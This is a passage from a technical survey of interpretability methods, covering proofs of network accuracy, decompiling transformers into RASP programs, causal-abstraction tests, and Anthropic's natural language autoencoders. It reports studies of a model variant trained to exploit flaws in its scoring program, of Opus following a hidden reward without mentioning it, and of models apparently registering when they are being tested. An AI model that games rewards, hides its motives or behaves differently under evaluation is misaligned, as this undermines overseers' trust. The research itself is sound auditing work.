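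Some critics doubt that proofs can guarantee safety in the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that any such proof depends on current physics and might stop applying when physicists revise it. The guarantee could also fail for more mundane reasons, such as a sensor breaking or someone tampering with a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that hardware needs formal models too, with limits on how far the models can be from reality, and list this among the unsolved problems.

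They also argue that there is no alternative to proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. For a computer with finitely many states, the only proof might be a list of every state, which could be too long to write down. Whether the approach is practical therefore depends on finding short proofs.

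### Proofs about the network itself

An explanation of a network can also help to prove things about the network without replacing it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 single-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

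A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each item in its input counts. In these networks, each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the network then copied whichever number got the most. If the input were 40 and three 39s, the 40 would get about 53% of the attention.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some value $b$:

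$$b = C(M) \;\le\; \Pr\big[\,M(t_1,t_2,t_3,t_4) = \max(t_1,t_2,t_3,t_4)\,\big]$$

$C$ is a calculation on the weights of the network $M$. A mathematical argument shows that $C$ never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The length of a proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. Of the 102 strategies compared, four show the pattern.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) |
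|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the parts of the network separately and check simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

The first proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and needs no explanation of how the network works. The second only considers lists with at most three different numbers, because Gross and colleagues prove that a network that is right on the relevant lists of this kind is also right on lists with more different numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof is about 16 times shorter again, but the accuracy it guarantees is far lower.

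The guarantee falls because a short proof must use the worst-case value for anything it doesn't calculate. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 on some inputs, and 10 and 0 on the others. Their sum is always 10. A proof that bounds each part separately can show only that each contributes at least 0, so it can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0. The difference between the last two rows of the table comes from handling such sums more carefully.

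These losses add up across a network. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights at once, each simplification introduced a small error. In practice the errors mostly didn't accumulate, but the proof had to allow for their worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. With some strategies, the accuracy the proof could guarantee was practically zero. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make the problem much worse in networks with many layers.

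A mistaken explanation can lower the guarantee here but can't make it false, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The guarantee can therefore be used to measure how faithfully the explanation describes the network's mechanism. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which attention depended more purely on the size of each number, as the explanation claimed.

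A guarantee about the network already in use is closer to what an auditor needs than a verified replacement, but it is much harder to obtain. The Dafny proof guarantees correct results for every pair of ten-digit numbers, while a short proof about a very simple transformer could guarantee only 70% accuracy, even though the transformer was almost always right. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming typical errors instead of the worst possible ones. That might work for larger networks, but it would produce estimates rather than proofs.

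## Programs derived from a transformer's weights

MIPS recorded a recurrent network's hidden states and searched for formulas that fit them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from a transformer's weights instead. The method first rewrites the whole network as an enormous program with exactly the same outputs, then deletes and simplifies lines for as long as the outputs stay nearly the same.

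The programs are written in a version of RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that a transformer can perform every operation in it. Theorists conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. But a network could handle longer inputs without containing the program. Earlier attempts to recover RASP programs mostly used transformers that researchers had built to contain one.

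### How attention becomes a program

A transformer reads a list of tokens, such as words or digits, and keeps a set of activations for each position. In every layer, several attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores the current position and every earlier one by comparing them with the current position. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses them to average the information at those positions. A small network then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its results to the activations it received and passes on the total.

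The language D-RASP (short for Decompiled RASP) has operations for all these steps. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token at each position and the position's number. Each value is one-hot, meaning a list with a 1 in the entry for that token or position and 0 everywhere else.

The operation `select` does the comparing. From position $i$, the score of position $s$ is

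$$\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^\top A\, k(s)$$

where $q$ and $k$ are variables and $A$ is a matrix. If both variables are one-hot, $A$ is simply a table in which one looks up the score for any two tokens. `aggregate` then averages a variable $w$ using these scores:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s\le i} \frac{\exp \alpha(i,s)}{\sum_{r\le i}\exp\alpha(i,r)}\; w(s)$$

`element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately, as the small network does. Finally, `project` uses a matrix to turn a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

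### An exact program with 16 million lines

At the start, the activations at position $i$ are $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot token and position, and $E$ and $P$ are learned weights. If $Q$ and $K$ are a head's weights for the two sides of the comparison, its score is

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_s + P p_s)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of token and position. The term that compares tokens with tokens is $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s$, which is a `select` line with $A = E^\top Q^\top K E$. This matrix has one row and one column per token, so a reader can look up how strongly a 7 attends to a 3. The formula no longer contains the network's activations, whose individual numbers usually mean little. Huang and colleagues treat the later layers the same way and prove that the finished program has the same outputs as the network.

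The proof assumes that layer normalisation, which divides the activations by their standard deviation, can divide them by a fixed number instead. The standard deviation depends on all the activations together, so dividing by it would stop the sum from splitting into separate terms. This assumption is plausible, because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with a fixed divisor and lost little performance.

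The program grows quickly because every head makes an averaged copy of every variable so far. With four heads, 2 variables become 10. Splitting the small network into one part per variable doubles that to 20, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so the number of lines grows about a hundredfold per layer once there are a few layers. In the fourth layer, 2,000 variables form 4 million pairs, so the four heads need 16 million `select` lines. The whole program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. By the same count, the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would need more than $10^{32}$ lines.

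### Cutting the program down

To find out which lines matter, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. Training then minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, M') + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities ($M'$) are from the original's ($M$). A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches less well. The pruning starts with connections between whole heads and layers, and only the survivors get split into separate lines, so no computer ever has to store all 16 million.

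The remaining matrices and functions still contain learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to swap each one for a primitive from a small library, such as a matrix that selects identical tokens or a function that keeps only the largest entry in a list. If no primitive fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

The paper calls a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training, so one differing token in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch. The program chosen is the shortest one that passes.

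### Counting and copying

One task is to find the most frequent symbol in a string. The 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrink to three lines. The first line averages `token` over all positions with equal weights. For the string "babcb", this gives 60% for b and 20% each for a and c, if we ignore the markers at the ends. The second line uses these shares as the output scores, and the third turns them into a prediction, which is b.

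Copying a list of numbers without repeats takes seven lines. Leaving out the special rules for markers, the program is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=bias)
7. prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)
```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and the output so far is 14, 23. The next number should be 6. Line 1 makes each position select the one before it, and line 2 copies the token from that earlier position into the variable `a1`. So `a1` holds 14 at the position of the input's 23, and 23 at the position of the 6. Line 3 searches the values of `a1` for the current token, 23, and finds it at the position of the 6. Line 4 fetches the 6, and line 5 gives it a high score. Line 6 adds a fixed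 preference for the end marker, which decides the output only when there is no number left to copy. If 23 appeared twice in the input, line 3 would find two matches, so the program works only when no number in the input repeats.

This mechanism is called an induction head. Researchers had already found it in large language models, and theorists had predicted it for this task, but here an automatic procedure found it.

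Most programs need more interpretation. Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the element-wise functions. For example, in a four-line program for nested brackets, the first line computes the shares of opening and closing brackets, and the second applies a function that matches no primitive. Huang and colleagues worked out from the function's inputs and outputs that it allows a closing bracket only if more brackets have opened than closed, and allows the string to end only if the two counts are equal.

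### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with one to four layers and one to four heads per layer, on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and the tests went up to 150. These are some of the results:

| Task | Layers, heads | Accuracy up to length 50 | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program found |
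|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 4, 4 | 100% | 99.7% | yes |
| Sorting | 1, 1 | 97.8% | 100% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 2, 1 | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 4, 4 | 100% | 0% | no |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | 4, 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 4, 2 | 50.0% | 0% | no |
| Strings without three 0s in a row | 2, 2 | 100% | 100% | no |

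Networks for 22 of the 28 tasks generalised to longer inputs, and 17 of those tasks yielded programs. The six tasks whose networks didn't generalise yielded none. On average, the final programs agreed with their networks on 95% of inputs. Binary addition, which MIPS had extracted from a recurrent network, failed because the transformer evidently hadn't learned the carry rule. It got half the sums wrong even at lengths seen in training.

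Whether a network yields a program is strongly but not perfectly linked to whether it generalises. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. On one of the copying tasks, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, none generalised but two yielded programs.

### What a failed extraction means

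Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to their method. They argue that a network that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of rules of thumb, so there is no short program to find. As evidence, they report that most of the networks that failed stayed dense after pruning, even when their original layer normalisation was kept.

Perhaps these networks only become tangled on long inputs, where their answers are erratic anyway. The team tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond it, requiring the pruned versions to match them only on the short inputs. Three then passed, but the other three still had almost no agreement with the originals once the divisor in layer normalisation was constant. After 1,400 training steps, the copying network was also accurate at the training lengths (99.9%), but no program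 could be extracted from it until it had finished training.

A network can be right almost every time without yielding a short program, which is a problem for any plan to replace networks with code. But a failed extraction doesn't prove that no short program exists. Extraction failed on the network for "no three 0s in a row", even though the rule is very simple and the network made no errors in its tests at any length. The network may well have learned something equally simple that depends on the divisor changing from input to input, which this form of D-RASP can't express. Luck in training also seems to matter, since the method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed at depth 3.

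Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They hope such models contain short programs for individual tasks, like the one for copying, but haven't tested this.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Match accuracy measures only output fidelity. A stricter test also compares how the program and the transformer behave when someone changes an intermediate step. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to protect the field from "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

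Addition shows how the test works. The carry rule has an intermediate variable, the carry, which is 1 for 27 + 38 and 0 for 21 + 34. If we compute 27 + 38 but insert the carry from 21 + 34, the rule gives 55 instead of 65. Suppose we think certain activations in a network hold the carry. We run the network on 21 + 34, record those activations, and insert them while it adds 27 and 38. If it answers 55, this is evidence that they hold the carry. We would not expect a network that had memorised its answers to produce 55.

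Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often such swaps have the same effect on both:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\big[\,N(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $h$ is the set of chosen activations, and $v$ is the variable they are supposed to hold. The network runs on input $x$ with the activations $h$ replaced by their values from a run on $x'$. A score of 100% means the algorithm predicts the effect of every swap tested.

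### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If a test like this left only one possible explanation, an extraction method could aim for that one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether it does, using networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", so the test would have to show which one this network uses.

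Researchers usually explain how a network computes something in one of two ways. One is to start from the network, find a circuit (a set of neurons and connections that performs the computation on its own), and then give each neuron in it a role. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. There were about 536 ways on average to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. They tested just two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

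A neuron can have several roles. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Both descriptions fit, but they lead to different accounts of the rest of the circuit.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when starting from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from the algorithm. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

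There are so many circuits partly because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some noise added in training), and many descriptions can agree on four cases. The 85 circuits also may not all be competing explanations, because a network with redundant routes to the answer contains several working circuits. The authors accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

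They discuss several responses. One is to choose the simplest explanation, but they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account, and in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one. Researchers could also require more of an explanation, such as a justification for every part of the network it leaves out. Or they could accept several explanations, as physicists accept the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. That would satisfy an auditor only if the explanations also agreed on inputs that nobody has tested.

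Decompilation may also have more than one answer. Huang and colleagues pruned 21 networks repeatedly with different settings. For 17 of them, every passing run kept a set of connections that either contained the published program's set or was contained in it. For the other four, at least one passing run kept a set for which neither was true. In another test, ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol kept seven different sets of connections but all yielded the same program, which is reassuring if the main goal is to recover the algorithm. However, all these runs used the same search method, and a different method might find other programs that pass.

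### Maps that make any algorithm fit

The carry might be spread over a whole layer instead of sitting in particular neurons, in which case swapping a few neurons would miss it. Researchers therefore often apply a reversible map $\varphi$ to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and convert back with $\varphi^{-1}$. They train the map to make the swaps work, and usually require it to be linear, so that each new number is a weighted sum of the activations.

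Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, when $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, that each layer's activations still identify the input, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate result itself instead of reading it from the network, and encode that result so that the network gives the desired answer.

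Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues compared Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm that checks the order of names. The task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training. As training went on, simpler maps could reach a perfect fit, so the complexity of the map is still somewhat informative.

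According to the paper, the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. This amounts to extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one of the paper's experiments, an algorithm that copies part of the input stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map, apparently because the map was too small.

A researcher who allows any map may find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but assumes that networks store information linearly (the linear representation hypothesis, which Boix-Adserà's method also needs). There is good evidence that networks store some information in other ways, so this restriction may cause the researcher to miss an algorithm that is there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow.

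This objection applies less to decompilation. The program's matrices start out as products of the network's weights, and the program has to match what the network does, including its mistakes, rather than an algorithm somebody chose in advance. Decompilation still has some freedom to fit, because Huang and colleagues train the constants behind closed gates and refit some of the functions. But their method often fails, so its successes are more informative than those of a test that even a random network can pass.

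### Comparing networks without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to the abundance of explanations by asking the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test, called Congruity, makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks how often a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network than to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are these frequencies for the two networks, the score is

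$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If both networks work the same way, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ and the score is 1. If variants are always closer to other variants of the same network, the score is 0. However, a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the networks work the same way, because the formula also gives 1 if $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$. This could happen when one network's variants are all very similar and the other's differ widely.

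Sun and Toneva first tried it on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers from each program. Pairs built from the same program scored high, pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting transformer averaged 0.01.

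They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion, at least on this task.

The test could also check an extracted program by using Tracr, software that compiles RASP programs into transformers, to turn the program back into a network and comparing that network with the original. But to make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts don't matter, and they relied on the published circuits for that. If several circuits fit the same network, as in the XOR example, the score may depend on which circuit they start from.

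## English descriptions of internal activations

Huang and colleagues could turn only small transformers into readable programs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works on some of the largest language models, but it describes only the state of one layer at one token, in a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to inspect Claude, the company's language model, before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

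An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is English.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first, the original network, stays fixed. As it processes a text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. The NLA has to describe one such list, $h$.

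The second copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector. A language model normally receives its prompt as one list of numbers per token, and here $h$ replaces one of those lists. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ in four or five short passages.

The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$, without seeing $h$ or the original text, and computes a guess $\hat h$ from its own activations at the last token. The loss is the average squared distance between the two lists:

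$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2, \qquad h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbalizer}}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat h$$

Fraser-Taliente's team first rescales every $h$ to length 1, so the loss ignores how large the activation was.

### Training the two copies

An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. The reconstructor learns to produce the activation at the snippet's last token from this summary. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from that activation, so its first descriptions imitate Claude's guesses about another model.

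The two copies then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with the verbalizer's descriptions as inputs and the real activations as targets. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because it picks separate words and no gradient passes back through those choices. It uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor's error scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. Leaving out minor adjustments, the verbalizer $V$ maximises

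$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0)$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its choice of words has moved since. A larger $\beta$ holds it closer to the style of the summaries. The first term alone would accept gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs did end in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

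### How much of the activation comes back

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, for example, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

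The warm start alone typically scores 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with the lowest score on Opus. Each NLA reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The NLAs therefore lose between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation at that layer, and we can't tell from the score whether an auditor would have wanted the missing part.

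### Rhymes, languages and rewards

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, so the team checked several by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", usually ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit rhyme.

To test whether this was a plan, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$. They then added it to the real activation at the line break while Opus was writing:

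$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. In a stricter test, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

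Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the answer was still in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the answer's language well before the answer began and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

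In the third case, a system prompt showed a formula that gave a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model as before. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit in the rhyme case might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a similar explanation is harder to defend here because the edit doesn't mention any particular number. However, the result is fragile because the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt. The team could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

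### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that the text picks out the right activation, but not that the text is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description that gives the apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "unfortunately", and then its role, which is that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording happened to shift $\hat h$.

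A false description can even allow perfect reconstruction. Suppose an NLA rebuilds every activation exactly. Now exchange "help" and "deceive" in everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor exchange them back before it reads. If $s$ stands for the exchange, $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, then

$$R\big(s(s(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)) = h$$

The loss is still zero and the FVE still 1, but wherever the old text correctly described a plan to deceive the user, the new text describes a plan to help the user.

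The warm start makes this exchange unlikely, because both copies begin with ordinary English and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to it. But that safeguard depends on the quality of the summaries, which are Claude's guesses about what a language model might be tracking. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which, as the objection predicts, NLAs with different warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although some gave much less plausible descriptions than others.

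### How much single claims matter

Claims about the text the network was reading are the easiest to check, and many are false. For a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text. They also found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference should have reduced it.

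When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. Some unsupported claims may be right about the activation, for example if they refer to a word the model is about to write. The descriptions do carry information, since another language model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

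To measure how much the reconstruction depends on any one claim, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and changed each to a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) ranks descriptions of an activation by how close their reconstructions are to the real activation. The correct description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer reconstruction than versions with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60% of the time, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from chance. On average, a light paraphrase that kept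 every claim true increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees, while a single false claim increased it by 0.06 degrees.

Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's own description was true, which is generous for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the 93% figure. If the original claim was also false, there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it, so the 60% may understate how well it can tell true claims from false ones. Both experiments still suggest that the reconstructor responds mainly to the general theme.

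### Interventions and their limits

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits to "rabbit" and "rewarded" changed what Opus did, but they argue that steering the model established this, not the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the reward experiment reveals a belief, because the steering may have worked like an extra line in the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers. The state could then be a belief or something else, such as a record of the instructions.

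The critics are right about the score, and Anthropic's researchers don't claim otherwise. The researchers recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and treating them as hypotheses to confirm by other methods. This can work well, as in the language case, where anyone could check the faulty training data even if the descriptions were wrong in places. The interventions also show that words about a state's role sometimes affect the reconstruction. The objection is therefore strongest against descriptions that nobody has checked by other methods.

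Some of these descriptions are hard to check. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that descriptions indicated Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and the share of descriptions that mentioned testing tended to fall. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal state registered only that a prompt looked artificial.

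They suggest a quick test for such claims: edit the claim, reconstruct the activation from both versions, and steer the model with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and the claim should be marked as unverified.

Evidence on whether the descriptions help investigators is mixed. Anthropic's researchers had automated auditors investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

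*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the NLA's developers, tested NLA descriptions on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 once the parameters `max` and `min` were renamed `a` and `b`. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge from a transcript whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and NLA descriptions didn't improve its judgement. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt being edited. But for the edits that did change the behaviour, they contained an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

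An auditor can succeed at the first task with a description that merely names the motive, but the second requires knowing what a state does. This difference fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction.

### One state on one input

Christiano's text $z$ was meant to contain what could be learned from a whole dataset, but an NLA's text describes only one activation. Suppose a network that adds by carrying is working on 27 + 38. A good description might mention that the network has a 1 to carry. The description would not contain the carry rule, and an auditor could not use it to predict the answer to 46 + 87. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently can't reveal which algorithms a model implements or how it combines information across layers.

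Collecting more descriptions helps only up to a point. Each takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million, and the team considers much longer conversations impractical. The descriptions also depend on the layer. In the auditing experiment, descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the network included the hidden motive, while those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through included particular habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

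Descriptions in words may miss some of what a network knows. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it. Fraser-Taliente's team is unsure whether an NLA would find such a trigger.

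## Second networks built from readable parts

A natural language autoencoder can describe a network's state at one layer, but not how the network gets from one state to the next. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to show those steps with a second network, built from readable parts and tied to the original's activations. Anthropic's version replaces some layers of an existing language model with readable imitations. OpenAI's version is a complete new transformer with very few connections, which the researchers then tried to link to an ordinary transformer.

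### Transcoders

Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is hard to read because a typical neuron in it responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts.

A transcoder is a much wider layer that learns to imitate the MLP with only a few of its units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda were among the researchers who developed the idea, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). If $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

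$$\mathbf{a} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

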